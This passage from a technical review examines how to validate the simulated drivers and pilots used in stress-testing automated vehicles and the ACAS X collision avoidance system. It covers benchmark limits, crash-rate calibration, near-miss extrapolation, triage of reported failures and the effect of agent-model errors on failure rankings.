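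*A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2021) splits the comparison into two stages. The tester first checks tactical behaviour, which is the driver's choice of manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or staying behind a truck. Where the model chooses a manoeuvre that people also choose, the tester then checks operational behaviour, which is how the driver carries out the manoeuvre, including its timing and safety margins.

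A single error measure can miss a crash. A simulated car that drifts into a vehicle in the next lane may be only a short distance from the path the human driver took, so its average position error is small.

Siebinga and colleagues tried the method on a driver model that a published controller for automated cars used to predict how people would respond. The model assumes that a driver maximises a weighted sum of four terms: keeping a desired speed, keeping to a lane, staying on the road and staying away from other vehicles. The weights are inferred from recorded driving using inverse reinforcement learning.

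The recordings came from drones above German motorways and contained 5,581 suitable lane changes to the left. The researchers fitted a separate simulated driver to each one. The fitting failed for 2,302 of them, which left 3,279. They then put each simulated driver into the situation it had learned from, with perfect knowledge of how the surrounding vehicles would move. They describe this as a best case for the model. The human driver had changed lanes every time, but the simulated drivers often did something else:

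| Simulated driver's behaviour | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the vehicle ahead | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

In total, 41.7% of cases ended in a crash or a road departure. The simulated drivers who did change lanes left smaller margins than the human drivers. At the moment of the lane change, their inverse time to collision (the closing speed divided by the gap to the vehicle ahead) averaged 0.47 per second, compared with 0.19 for the human drivers. A higher value means less time before a collision.

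Much of the trouble came from how the formula represents collision avoidance. It penalises closeness to other vehicles within an area of fixed shape, but human drivers often enter that area when they change lanes. The algorithm can fit this behaviour only by giving collision avoidance a low weight. With that weight, the simulated driver may stay in its lane and run into the vehicle ahead.

The study covers one model with a planning horizon of only a fifth of a second, so the 41.7% figure does not apply to other driver models. But the study shows that a model fitted to safe human driving can still drive unsafely in simulation.

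### Why a good one-step prediction can drift

When a model predicts one step ahead from a recording, every prediction starts from a situation that a human driver produced. In closed-loop simulation, the model's own output becomes its next input. A small steering error puts the car off its usual line, where the training data contain fewer examples, so the next prediction is likely to be worse. Other simulated vehicles then react to the misplaced car, which spreads the error to them.

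A tester should check the agent model in runs at least as long as those in the planned search, because errors are more likely in longer runs. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of making an error from which it cannot recover. In an 8-second run with 80 steps, this happens about 8% of the time. Yan and colleagues simulate up to an hour in steps of 0.4 seconds, and over those 9,000 steps such an error would be almost certain.

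Recent learned models still have this problem. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of SMART, a token-based traffic model, with extra closed-loop training. When the model drove one car among replayed human traffic, that car collided in 4.4% of cases and left the road in 1.1%. When the model controlled all the agents, 6.1% collided and 53.5% left the road.

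Cornelisse and colleagues trained their own driving policy mainly by having it interact with copies of itself, using 30 minutes of human driving as a guide. When it controlled all the agents, only 0.2% collided and 0.5% left the road, so drift is avoidable. However, the training penalised every collision, which also discourages the human errors that a stress test needs.

Closed-loop checks should also include a vehicle that the traffic model does not control, because the system under test may drive in ways the recordings do not contain. *AutoWorld* reports such a test on nuPlan, in which the collision rate among the other simulated vehicles varied with the planner driving this car. The rate was 8.93% with a rule-based planner and 11.32% with a learned one.

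### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The best-known public comparison of traffic models is the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. As Waymo's *Sim Agents* explains, a model receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible continuations, each 8 seconds long. The scoring software builds histograms from these continuations and uses them to calculate how likely the recorded continuation was. It does this for measures including speed, acceleration, distance and time to collision, collisions, leaving the road and running red lights, then combines the results into one realism score.

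The leading scores are now close. *AutoWorld* lists nine models between 0.7731 and 0.7865. Its own model scores highest, with DecompGAIL just behind at 0.7864. For comparison, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, under the 2024 version of the score. According to Waymo's *Challenges*, the leaderboards remain open in 2026, although no formal competition is being held.

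A high score is weak evidence that a model handles rare events well. Cornelisse notes in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy* that collisions and road departures make up half the score, but that the score records only whether each run had such an event. If nobody crashed in the recording, a model that never crashes gets the full collision score. A model that crashes once in 100,000 runs would score practically the same, so this part of the score can detect traffic that crashes far too often but not traffic that is too safe.

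The measures of speed and acceleration mostly reward ordinary driving. *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the weight of linear speed as 5%. Distance and time to collision are more relevant to rare failures, but only if the tester looks at their smallest values instead of the average score. The benchmark also doesn't measure when events happen within a run. In a stress test, braking a second too late may cause a crash, but a driver who does so can have the same distribution of accelerations as one who brakes in time.

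Labelling errors also distort the ranking. In a sample of 5,000 training scenarios, Cornelisse found that 4.2% of recorded trajectories appeared to include a collision and 16.3% a road departure, and attributed the collisions almost entirely to faulty labels. A copy of the human driving with all these events removed scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025) describes a safer model that scored lower because noise made the recorded car appear to hit the edge of the road.

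Two further points limit what a tester can conclude from the leaderboard. *RLFTSim* (2026) uses the realism score as a training reward, so a high score for a model trained this way is no longer an independent check of its realism. The benchmark also scores only selected agents. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) therefore also reports collisions, road departures and traffic violations for every moving agent. A tester should do the same, since any of these agents could encounter the system under test.

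### Rates of near misses and crashes

Simulated traffic can look normal and still be much too safe. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) describes a test of the same automated driving model in two simulated environments, with 5 million runs of 400 metres in each. The model had no accidents in SUMO, but it had 276, or about one in 18,000 runs, in an environment built to match the distribution of real driving behaviour.

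NeuralNDE went further by comparing simulated crashes with real ones. Yan and colleagues collected trajectories from roadside sensors at a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and trained a neural network to predict a Gaussian distribution over each vehicle's next action. On its own, the network caused too many crashes because its training data was almost all normal driving, so they added a module that detects imminent conflicts. The module allows each conflict to proceed with a set probability and otherwise passes it to another network that corrects the vehicles' movements.

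In about 15,000 hours of simulation, NeuralNDE produced 1.25 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, compared with 1.21 × 10⁻⁴ at the real roundabout. Yan and colleagues found that the types and severity of the simulated crashes also closely matched police reports from 2016 to 2020. They measured near misses by post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there, and its distribution also resembled the real one.

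The simulated crash rate matches the real one partly because the researchers chose the probability of letting a conflict go ahead to reproduce real crash statistics. The match doesn't show that the model could predict the crash rate at another roundabout. A stronger test would fit the model to data from some years or places and compare its predictions with data from others. AST would also have to include the module's random decisions in its likelihood score, since the network's Gaussian describes the movements before any correction.

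More recent work adds human errors to rule-based traffic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts from the Intelligent Driver Model and a lane-changing rule, then sets the probabilities of various human errors so that the rate, types and locations of simulated crashes match crash data from Michigan. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) states that such a calibration assumes the crash rate from an error is proportional to how often the error occurs. That assumption fails when a crash requires two errors at once. If both drivers must be inattentive, doubling the rate of inattention makes the crash four times as frequent.

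A model can also match real crash rates because its errors cancel out. For example, a model with too many distracted drivers and too few who follow closely could produce the right number of rear-end crashes. AST would then rank the failures incorrectly, so the tester should also compare the causes of crashes where police reports or videos show them.

### How much data a rare behaviour needs

All these checks depend on having seen the behaviour in question. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of encounters, the probability of not seeing it in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

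$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that a behaviour occurs in fewer than one in a million encounters, a tester needs about three million encounters without it. If the behaviour occurs once in n encounters, the upper limit on its rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

In the lane-change study, none of the 3,279 human drivers collided. If these lane changes are independent and representative, the upper limit on the human collision rate is about 1 in 1,100. This is more than enough data to reject a model that collides in 26.7% of cases, but not enough to distinguish a model that collides once in 10,000 lane changes from one that collides once in a million.

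Even large driving datasets are small by this standard. Cornelisse and colleagues report that the Waymo training data contains 52 days of driving by the recording vehicle. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is about 37,000 miles. Yan and colleagues cite a human crash rate of about one per million miles. At that rate, the recording vehicle would be expected to have 0.04 crashes. Even if every scene included 30 other vehicles that each drove as far, the expected total would be only about one crash.

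Encounters are often not independent, which makes the effective n smaller. If 1,000 drivers each contribute 3,000 encounters, the data contain three million encounters but only 1,000 people. The upper limit on the share of drivers with a lasting habit, such as never checking the blind spot, is then closer to 3 in 1,000 than to one in a million.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are more common than crashes, so researchers can use them to estimate crash rates from less data. *An Open Case-based Reasoning Framework for Personalized On-board Driving Assistance* (2022) uses 760 near-crashes and 68 crashes from the 100-Car study, which recorded everyday driving in instrumented cars. Extreme value methods fit a curve to the most dangerous near misses and extend it to the point of collision.

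In one common version, the tester chooses a threshold, such as a post-encroachment time of one second, and measures how far each near miss falls below it. If Y is that shortfall, the generalised Pareto distribution gives

$$P(Y > y) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ). A crash corresponds to a shortfall of the full second.

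Suppose 1% of encounters fall below the threshold and σ is 0.2 seconds. The estimated crash rate is about one in 15,000 encounters if ξ is 0, one in 100,000 if ξ is −0.1, and one in 5,800 if ξ is 0.1. If ξ is −0.2, the estimated rate is zero. With 100 near misses, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1, so all of these values may fit the data reasonably well.

The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. This is plausible for crashes in which the driver braked or swerved too late. But a near-crash in the 100-Car data involves, by definition, a rapid evasive manoeuvre, and a driver who is looking at a phone may crash without attempting one. Near misses by attentive drivers are little help in estimating how often that happens.

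The threshold must also be strict enough for the curve to fit, yet leave enough near misses to estimate it. The events should be independent, and traffic conditions should stay similar or the model should include them explicitly. Measurement errors matter too. At the Ann Arbor roundabout, the sensors recorded positions every 0.4 seconds, which is coarse when a few tenths of a second separate a near miss from a crash.

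A tester can fit the same curve to real and simulated near misses and compare the results, including their uncertainty. If crash records exist for the location, the tester should also check whether the curve from real near misses predicts the actual number of crashes. Agreement would support the overall crash rate but not the probability of any particular sequence of behaviour, which AST's ranking depends on.

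### What to do when a check fails

The acceptable size of a mismatch depends on the system under test, and the tester should set the limit before seeing the results. Under Markkula and Dogar's criterion, an error is acceptable if it doesn't change the outcome of any relevant interaction, which usually rules out errors in when drivers brake.

The right fix depends on how the model fails. If it gives zero probability to behaviour in the held-out data, the tester should add that behaviour, even if its probability is only a rough estimate. If the simulated traffic becomes unrealistic as a run goes on, the tester can retrain the model, restrict the search to shorter runs that pass the checks, or use a simpler model where the learned one fails. Yan and colleagues do something similar in a small road network, using NeuralNDE at an intersection and a roundabout and rule-based drivers on the roads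 between them. If the traffic crashes too rarely, the tester should add human errors instead of raising the noise on every movement, which would also distort ordinary driving.

After any repair to the model, the tester needs fresh data for the next check, because the data that guided the repair cannot test it independently. The tester must also repeat the earlier checks, since a change that corrects the crash rate may distort the distribution of speeds or gaps.

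Sometimes the available data cannot show how common a behaviour is. The tester can still use the search for falsification, to find failures that engineers should examine, but should not present their order as a ranking by real-world likelihood. A failure probability calculated from the same model would have the same weakness.

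## Judging the failures that the search reports

A simulated failure can come from a flaw in the system under test, from a simulated driver or pilot who does something real people hardly ever do, or from a search that returned a far-fetched accident and missed a likelier one. An agent model that passed every check against data can still produce an odd individual run, so the tester has to look at the failures themselves. Four steps help to sort them:

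1. Replay the failure and confirm that it happens again.
2. Ask whether the other agents behaved plausibly, from the starting situation onwards.
3. Ask whether the system under test could have avoided the outcome.
4. Decide whether the fault lies in the system, the agent model or the search.

The second and third steps need separate answers, because a system can have a real flaw that only shows when someone else behaves strangely.

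| | The system could have avoided it | The system could not have avoided it |
|---|---|---|
| The other agents behaved plausibly | Fault in the system | Remaining risk, unless acting earlier would have helped |
| The other agents behaved implausibly | Flaw in the system, but its place in the ranking is unreliable | Fault in the agent model |

Search error can affect any of the four cells, since a likelier version of the same accident may exist.

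### Replaying a failure and stripping it down

A simulated run should depend only on its starting situation and its disturbances, or on the seeds that generated them. If a replay does not end in the same failure, the simulator has randomness that the search does not control, and the reported likelihood is incomplete. A replay can also expose errors in the simulator. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, traced a few odd failure paths to abnormal steering after the vehicles had collided.

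The tester can then set one disturbance at a time to its most likely value and run the simulation again. If the failure still occurs, that disturbance was not needed to cause it, and the simpler path is usually more likely than the one the search reported. The tester can then examine whether the remaining disturbances are plausible. If the search chose seeds, the tester must first record the disturbances they produced.

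### Checking what the other agents did

The likelihood score cannot show whether an agent behaved plausibly, because it comes from the same agent model that may be wrong. The tester needs outside evidence, such as recordings of similar situations or the opinions of experienced pilots and drivers.

Some researchers try to keep behaviour plausible during the search. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) trains a search to steer several ships towards a ship with a collision avoidance system. The reward encourages interception and discourages abrupt changes of course. But a smooth course can also be implausible, for example if a ship keeps adjusting its heading to meet another ship that is trying to get away.

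Agents trained to drive safely can also behave strangely. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tested a car's planning software at simulated intersections. They had trained the other vehicles to follow a route without colliding, but in one group of collisions another car left its course and headed aggressively for the tested car.

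### Asking whether the system could have avoided the failure

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most studies did not consider whether a failure was avoidable. The rest used several kinds of test, which can give conflicting results.

The test that takes the least work assigns fault from the positions and speeds at the moment of contact. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses such rules from the nuPlan benchmark. A car is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It is not at fault if it is standing still, or if another vehicle hits it from behind while it keeps its lane. However, the car is always at fault for contact with a pedestrian or another vulnerable road user. Read literally, this applies even when a pedestrian walks into a parked car. These rules assign blame by convention, and may not show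 whether the car could have prevented the collision.

A kinematic test asks whether the car had enough room or time. In *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim call a collision avoidable if, at any instant in the last two seconds, the car had at least 5 metres of space to one side or more clear road ahead than

$$d_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} + 1.5,$$

where v is its speed in metres per second and a is a braking rate of 6.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the required distance is about 32 metres. The formula includes no reaction time, and half a second would add 10 metres.

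Oddly, the test also counts a collision as avoidable when a stationary car is hit from behind and the road ahead is clear, because the required distance for a stationary car is only 1.5 metres. Ghazal and colleagues call their measure weak evidence of a correctable flaw and say that they chose its thresholds themselves. With the same driving software, the avoidable share was 39.8% in one setup and 80.3% in another with a different speed policy for the car.

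The most informative test of a reported failure is to rewind the simulation and see whether the car could have avoided it by driving differently. Nishiyama and colleagues start again from two seconds before the collision, up to 100 times, with different planner settings. If none of these avoids the collision, they hand the car to a separate driving policy, which picks the action with the lowest estimated risk at each step. In 15,000 runs of one crossing scene, the car had 235 collisions. Different settings avoided 102 of them and the replacement policy avoided another 53, leaving 80 that they classify as unavoidable.

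"Unavoidable" here means that neither method found a way to avoid the collision in the last two seconds. The tested car drove at no more than 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it could stop in that time. A car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop, but it is only 60 metres from a stationary obstacle two seconds before reaching it. Even if the car had seen the obstacle from 200 metres and done nothing, braking in the last two seconds would not prevent the collision, and the test could wrongly label it unavoidable. The tester should therefore rewind to the point where a competent driver would have begun to respond.

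The verdict also depends on the agent model, because the other vehicles react during the rerun. If the car avoids the collision only because another driver gives way immediately, the collision may be less avoidable than it looks.

### The near mid-air collisions of ACAS X

The search by Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. The researchers started the aircraft in positions likely to lead to a near mid-air collision, and the search then steered them towards one, so these figures are not collision rates. The two figures also can't be compared with each other, because the starting situations came from different models and the search had 2,000 runs per two-aircraft encounter but 1,000 per three-aircraft encounter.

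Every verdict depends on the pilot model, in which pilots always comply with advisories, although real pilots sometimes do not. The simulated pilots respond five seconds after the first advisory and three seconds after each later one, following the previous advisory until then. The sensors have no noise, so none of these failures depends on the kind of sensor error that the pedestrian study searched over.

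Lee and colleagues grouped the collisions by hand. Applying the four steps to what they describe gives these verdicts:

| Reported failure | Pilots' behaviour | Could ACAS X have prevented it? | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft receive conflicting coordination messages | They obey | Yes, with a different coordination rule | System |
| Aircraft cross in altitude before the pilot responds | Possible, but it needs several well-timed manoeuvres | Perhaps, with an earlier or different advisory | System, with a ranking that depends on the pilot model |
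| Pilot manoeuvres against the advisory, then obeys | Not normal | It did in most such cases | Agent model |
| Aircraft suddenly climbs or descends towards another as they pass | Rarer than the model predicts | Only by intervening earlier, with more alerts | Agent model |
| Third aircraft closes the space between two others | Extremely rare | Unclear | Undecided |

The coordination failure is the clearest design fault. When two aircraft meet, their collision avoidance systems exchange messages so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, each pair coordinates separately, so one aircraft can receive conflicting messages from the other two. Normally that aircraft stays level while the others go around it. In the encounters that the search found, all three received conflicting messages, and the system told all three to hold the same vertical rate. They followed the instruction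 and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation.

Perfect compliance with the advisory leads to this failure, so it does not depend on strange behaviour. The development team already knew about the problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it. The simulation is much weaker evidence of how often the failure happens, because the circular starting arrangement is not based on radar data and may produce conflicting messages more often than ordinary traffic.

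The altitude-crossing failure is harder to classify. In one example, an aircraft is told to climb, but it crosses below the other aircraft during the pilot's five-second response delay, so the pilot starts to climb from underneath. ACAS X reverses the advisory, but the pilot needs another three seconds to respond, and the near mid-air collision occurs 36 seconds into the encounter. A system that allowed for a crossing during the delay might have given better advice. But a pilot who responded after two seconds might never have crossed, so this failure's rank depends on the fixed delay.

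Simulated pilots manoeuvre against the advisory because the encounter model still sets their course during the five-second delay. Lee and colleagues found that the manoeuvre usually had to be very aggressive to cause a collision. A tester could rerun these cases with the pilot holding a steady course during the delay. If a collision no longer occurs, it depended on the doubtful behaviour, and the tester should correct the pilot model before asking for changes to ACAS X.

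In the sudden manoeuvres, two aircraft are flying level at different altitudes and are about to pass when one accelerates vertically towards the other. If they collide within five seconds of the first advisory, no advisory can help, because the simulated pilot has not yet responded. Real pilots would normally know about the other aircraft by then, because ACAS X issues traffic alerts well before the first advisory. The simulator omits these alerts, so Lee and colleagues consider such manoeuvres even rarer than their model predicts.

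They point out that the designers could make ACAS X intervene before such a manoeuvre begins, but that it would then issue more alerts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the manoeuvre is, and the model gets that frequency wrong. A tester who trusted the ranking could push the designers to make the system worse for ordinary flights.

### Why a path density is not a probability

Lee and colleagues report a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the altitude-crossing encounter. Any exact value of a continuous quantity has probability zero, and the probability that the quantity falls within a small range is roughly the density times the width of the range. The reported density therefore shouldn't be read as odds of about one in 200 quadrillion.

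Suppose a pedestrian's acceleration follows a bell curve centred at zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². The probability density at zero is about 4 per m/s², so the probability that the acceleration lies within 0.01 m/s² of zero is about 4 × 0.02, or 8%.

The densities multiply over a whole path, so the result depends heavily on the units. If a pedestrian has zero acceleration at each of a path's 40 steps, nothing unusual happens, and the path's density is about 4⁴⁰, or 10²⁴. If the tester measures the same accelerations in centimetres per second squared, the density at each step is 100 times smaller, and the path's density becomes about 10⁻⁵⁶, even though the pedestrian's behaviour is the same.

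A very small density therefore does not show that a failure is rare. The ratio between two densities is more useful, provided that both paths start from the same situation, have the same number of steps and include the same random quantities. A tester can draw 1,000 random runs from the failure's starting situation and calculate their densities over the same number of steps. If these runs typically have a density of 10⁻¹⁵ and the failure has a density of 10⁻¹⁸, the failure's exact path is about 1,000 times less likely than the path of a typical run. This ratio does not give the probability of such an accident, which also depends on how many similar paths lead to it.

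The three-aircraft coordination failure has a density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, which is 100 billion times that of the altitude crossing. This ratio does not measure their relative likelihood, because the encounters differ in number of aircraft, length and starting situation.

The score also leaves out how unusual the starting situation is. The highest density that Lee and colleagues report for a single encounter is 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, yet they describe that kind of encounter as operationally very rare, because one aircraft turns while climbing at more than 80 feet per second. If an aircraft is already in a steep climb when the simulation starts, the score includes no penalty for the climb. In another encounter, the researchers could not tell whether or how the aircraft could have reached their starting positions.

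### Comparing ACAS X with TCAS under one agent model

In differential stress testing, the search looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. It runs two simulators side by side with the same starting situation and the same random seeds. If A is the system under test and B the baseline, the total reward for a run is

$$R_E\left(F_A - F_B\right) - (1-F_A)\,d_A + (1-F_B)\,d_B + \sum_t \left(\log p_{A,t} + \log p_{B,t}\right).$$

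F_A equals 1 if A fails and 0 otherwise, d_A is A's miss distance, and p_A,t is the density of A's disturbance at step t. The terms for B are defined the same way. The reward is highest when A fails, B stays well clear, and both paths are likely.

Comparing the two systems also provides evidence about whether a collision was avoidable. If TCAS gets the aircraft safely past each other and ACAS X does not, a system with the same inputs and outputs could prevent the collision. In one such encounter, two aircraft approach at high vertical rates. TCAS issues no advisory, and they pass safely. ACAS X issues advisories for both to level off, but they cross in altitude before the pilots can respond, and a stronger advisory then brings them back together. Such high vertical rates are unusual, but the near mid-air collision would not have happened without the advisories.

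Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 encounters in each direction and kept the ten best paths from each encounter. They found 28 paths in which only ACAS X had a near mid-air collision, from 10 starting situations, and 39 in which only TCAS did, from 22 starting situations. Counting starting situations is fairer than counting paths, because paths from the same start can be close variations of one another. If either system were equally likely to be the one that failed in each of the 32 starting situations, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The result favours ACAS X, but not strongly. It also measures how often the search found failures, which may differ from how often the systems fail in service.

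It might seem that errors in the pilot model cancel out when both systems face the same simulated pilots. To see when they do, let m(b) be the model's probability of behaviour b, and f_A(b) and f_B(b) the probabilities that each system fails when it occurs. The difference in failure probability is

$$\Delta = \sum_b m(b)\left[f_A(b) - f_B(b)\right].$$

If two systems fail equally often under some behaviour, an error in that behaviour's probability does not affect the difference between their overall failure rates. It still changes the ratio, because adding the same number of failures to both systems makes them look more alike. If the systems fail at different rates under the behaviour, the error also affects the difference and can change which system appears safer.

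For example, suppose system A fails in 20% of encounters with a sudden climb and 2% of those with a slow pilot, while system B fails in 5% and 10%. If 1 in every 1,000 encounters involves a sudden climb and 10 in every 1,000 involve a slow pilot, A fails 400 times per million encounters and B fails 1,050 times. If a faulty model swaps the two frequencies, the estimates become 2,020 for A and 600 for B. The faulty model makes B look safer than A, even though both systems met the same simulated pilots.

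Lee and colleagues note that ACAS X tends to alert late, which reduces unnecessary alerts but can hurt when vertical rates are high. In several of the encounters where only ACAS X failed, TCAS succeeded because it issued its advisories earlier. If pilots took longer than five seconds to respond, they would probably use up ACAS X's smaller margin first. In one of the encounters where only TCAS failed, ACAS X alerted slightly earlier, so a longer delay there could hurt TCAS more. Fewer unnecessary alerts might also make real pilots more willing to comply, but the simulated pilots always comply with both systems.

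Testing two systems with the same seeds does not guarantee that the simulated pilots will behave identically. Once the systems issue different advisories, the aircraft enter different states, and the same seed can produce different manoeuvres. One system may then fail because its pilots happened to turn the wrong way. A tester can check this by rerunning both systems many times with new seeds from the moment they diverge.

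Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that ACAS X also does better in random simulation, by margins that vary between sets of encounters. This agreement is evidence against a large search error, but it is evidence against model error only to the extent that the random simulations used different pilot models.

Sitorus and colleagues report that their maritime search could be made effective against another version of the collision avoidance system. If a search trained on the old version finds fewer collisions with the new one, the new version may be safer, or the search may still be tuned to the old version's weaknesses. Retraining the search on the new version helps to distinguish between these explanations.

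### Search error in a commercial trucking study

In their July 2026 trucking study, Warner and colleagues ran two searches on the same commercial planner with the same noise model. The first was AST. The second trained a diffusion model on random noise sequences, kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to the other vehicle, and repeated the process with new sequences from the trained model.

| Method | Runs in evaluation | Runs ending in a collision | Mean log-probability of the failures | Computing cost per collision |
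|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | None found | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.023 |
| Diffusion sampler | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.518 |

AST's 94.6% collision rate measures how well the search had learned to make the truck crash, not how often the truck would crash in cut-ins. AST needed far less computation to produce collisions, but those collisions were also far less likely. The gap of about 1,380 in mean log-probability corresponds to a factor of roughly 10⁵⁹⁹ in path density.

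The method is supposed to find the most likely failure, so a gap of this size under one noise model is strong evidence of search error. However, the log-probability of a failure is a sum over only the steps up to the collision. If AST's collisions happened later, their sums contain more terms, and comparing the log-probabilities per step would show how much of the gap this explains.

The tuning runs also suggest search error. Warner and colleagues changed one setting of AST at a time and trained each version for 300 runs. The average log-probability ranged from about −1,190 to −7,510, although the truck and the noise model stayed the same. The highest average came from a setting that produced collisions in only 3% of runs. Computing limits kept the tuning short, and better settings might well narrow the gap.

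Some of the noise in these failures was not needed for the collision. To cause a collision, the noise had to make the other vehicle appear too far to the left, but AST first pushed its apparent position to the right. Stripping down the path, as described above, would remove this push and, if the truck still crashed, give a likelier failure. The researchers also found that AST tends to repeat a single pattern of failure.

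Warner and colleagues separated planner failures from unavoidable collisions by calculating the deceleration the truck needed to avoid the other vehicle. Of the nine collisions that the diffusion sampler found, they classify five as planner failures and four as unavoidable, because in those four the required deceleration exceeded the truck's limit of 7 m/s² at some point. On average, however, it exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. If the other vehicle was already in the truck's path before then, earlier braking might have prevented the collision.

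The study provides little evidence about errors in models of other drivers, because both searches varied only the truck's perception, not the cut-in. Before blaming the planner for a failure, a tester would have to compare the cut-in with recordings of real cut-ins.

Measuring search error directly requires knowing the true failures. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues obtained a reference set by running random simulations of an intersection for three weeks on a computer cluster. Of their four scenarios, the one with the rarest failures took 707 million runs to produce 1,028 failures. They then tested a diffusion sampler and the cross-entropy method, an older technique that repeatedly fits a bell curve to the most dangerous samples. As in the trucking study, the searches varied only sensor noise.

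The cross-entropy method found no failures in the rarest scenario. In the others it produced too many failures of rare kinds and missed some common ones. The diffusion sampler did better, but on a coverage scale from 0 to 1 it scored 0.80 in the rarest scenario and only 0.43 in another. Neither method is AST, but the study shows that a search can return many genuine failures and still mislead testers about which ones are common. Most testers cannot do 707 million runs, so they can only compare several searches, which may all miss the same failure.

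### Changing the reward to avoid useless failures

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, tried to make the search itself avoid both failures that the car could not prevent and repeats of failures already found.

To deal with unavoidable failures, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that defines a safe distance and the proper response when a vehicle gets closer than that. The search then counted a collision as a failure only if the car had broken the rules in more than a chosen share of the time steps. If a run ended without such a failure, the reward used the share of time steps in which the car broke the rules instead of the distance between car and pedestrian. The printed formula subtracts this share, which would steer the search away from rule-breaking. The accompanying explanation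 implies the opposite, so anyone who reuses the method should check the sign.

The researchers sampled 1,000 runs from each trained search in a scene with one car and one pedestrian. The car had done nothing wrong in most of the collisions found with the ordinary reward, but it had broken the rules in every collision found with the changed reward, usually for more than a quarter of the run. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who walked out in front of it.

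Whether the car is at fault depends on the numbers in the rules. Corso and colleagues assumed that the car responds instantly and must be able to brake at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity. At 11.1 m/s, the safe distance to a pedestrian directly ahead is then about 9 metres, so a car that starts braking 12 metres away is acting properly. If they had assumed braking at 0.4 times gravity, the safe distance would be about 16 metres, and the same car would be at fault.

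To reduce repeats, the researchers added a bonus for failures whose paths differ from those already found. They tested it with two cars and two pedestrians at a crossing and asked for 25 failures:

| Type of failure | Ordinary reward | Reward with a bonus for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian moves too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car fails to brake enough for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

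In every failure found with the ordinary reward, the first car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then came too close to the car. In the same number of iterations, the search with the bonus found ten failures that may point to flaws in the driving software.

Neither change repairs the pedestrian model, in which people are still as likely as before to walk into stopped cars. The changes only steer the search toward other failures. A reward that accepts only rule-breaking by the car can also hide evidence that the pedestrian model is wrong, because it discards collisions in which the pedestrian behaved absurdly. The tester should therefore keep some results from the ordinary search.

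The changed rewards also alter what the ranking means. If the reward includes a bonus for difference, the search may rank an unusual failure above a likelier one that resembles an earlier find. The tester can restore the original order among the reported failures by rescoring them with the agent model alone, but this does not recover likelier failures that the search passed over.

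## How errors in the agent model change the ranking and probability of failures

AST returns failing paths and their densities, but not the total probability of failure. Estimating that probability requires accounting for every failing path, including those the search never reported. Errors in the agent model can change both the ranking of the failures and their total probability. An error that barely changes the ranking can change the probability a lot, and vice versa.

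### A failure with a known probability

A small numerical example shows both effects. An agent produces one disturbance at each of ten time steps, such as the amount by which a driver brakes harder than expected. In the model, the disturbances are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The system under test fails if the disturbances add up to 15 or more.

The sum of the disturbances follows a bell curve with standard deviation √10, or about 3.16. A sum of 15 is therefore 4.74 standard deviations above the mean, and

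$$P_{\text{fail}} = P\left(Z \ge \frac{15}{\sqrt{10}}\right) \approx 1.05 \times 10^{-6},$$

where Z is a standard normal variable.

The most likely failing path has a disturbance of 1.5 at every step, because uneven disturbances that total 15 have a larger sum of squares and so a lower density. Its log-likelihood is 10 × 1.5²/2 = 11.25 lower than that of a run without disturbances. AST searches for the failure with the smallest such reduction.

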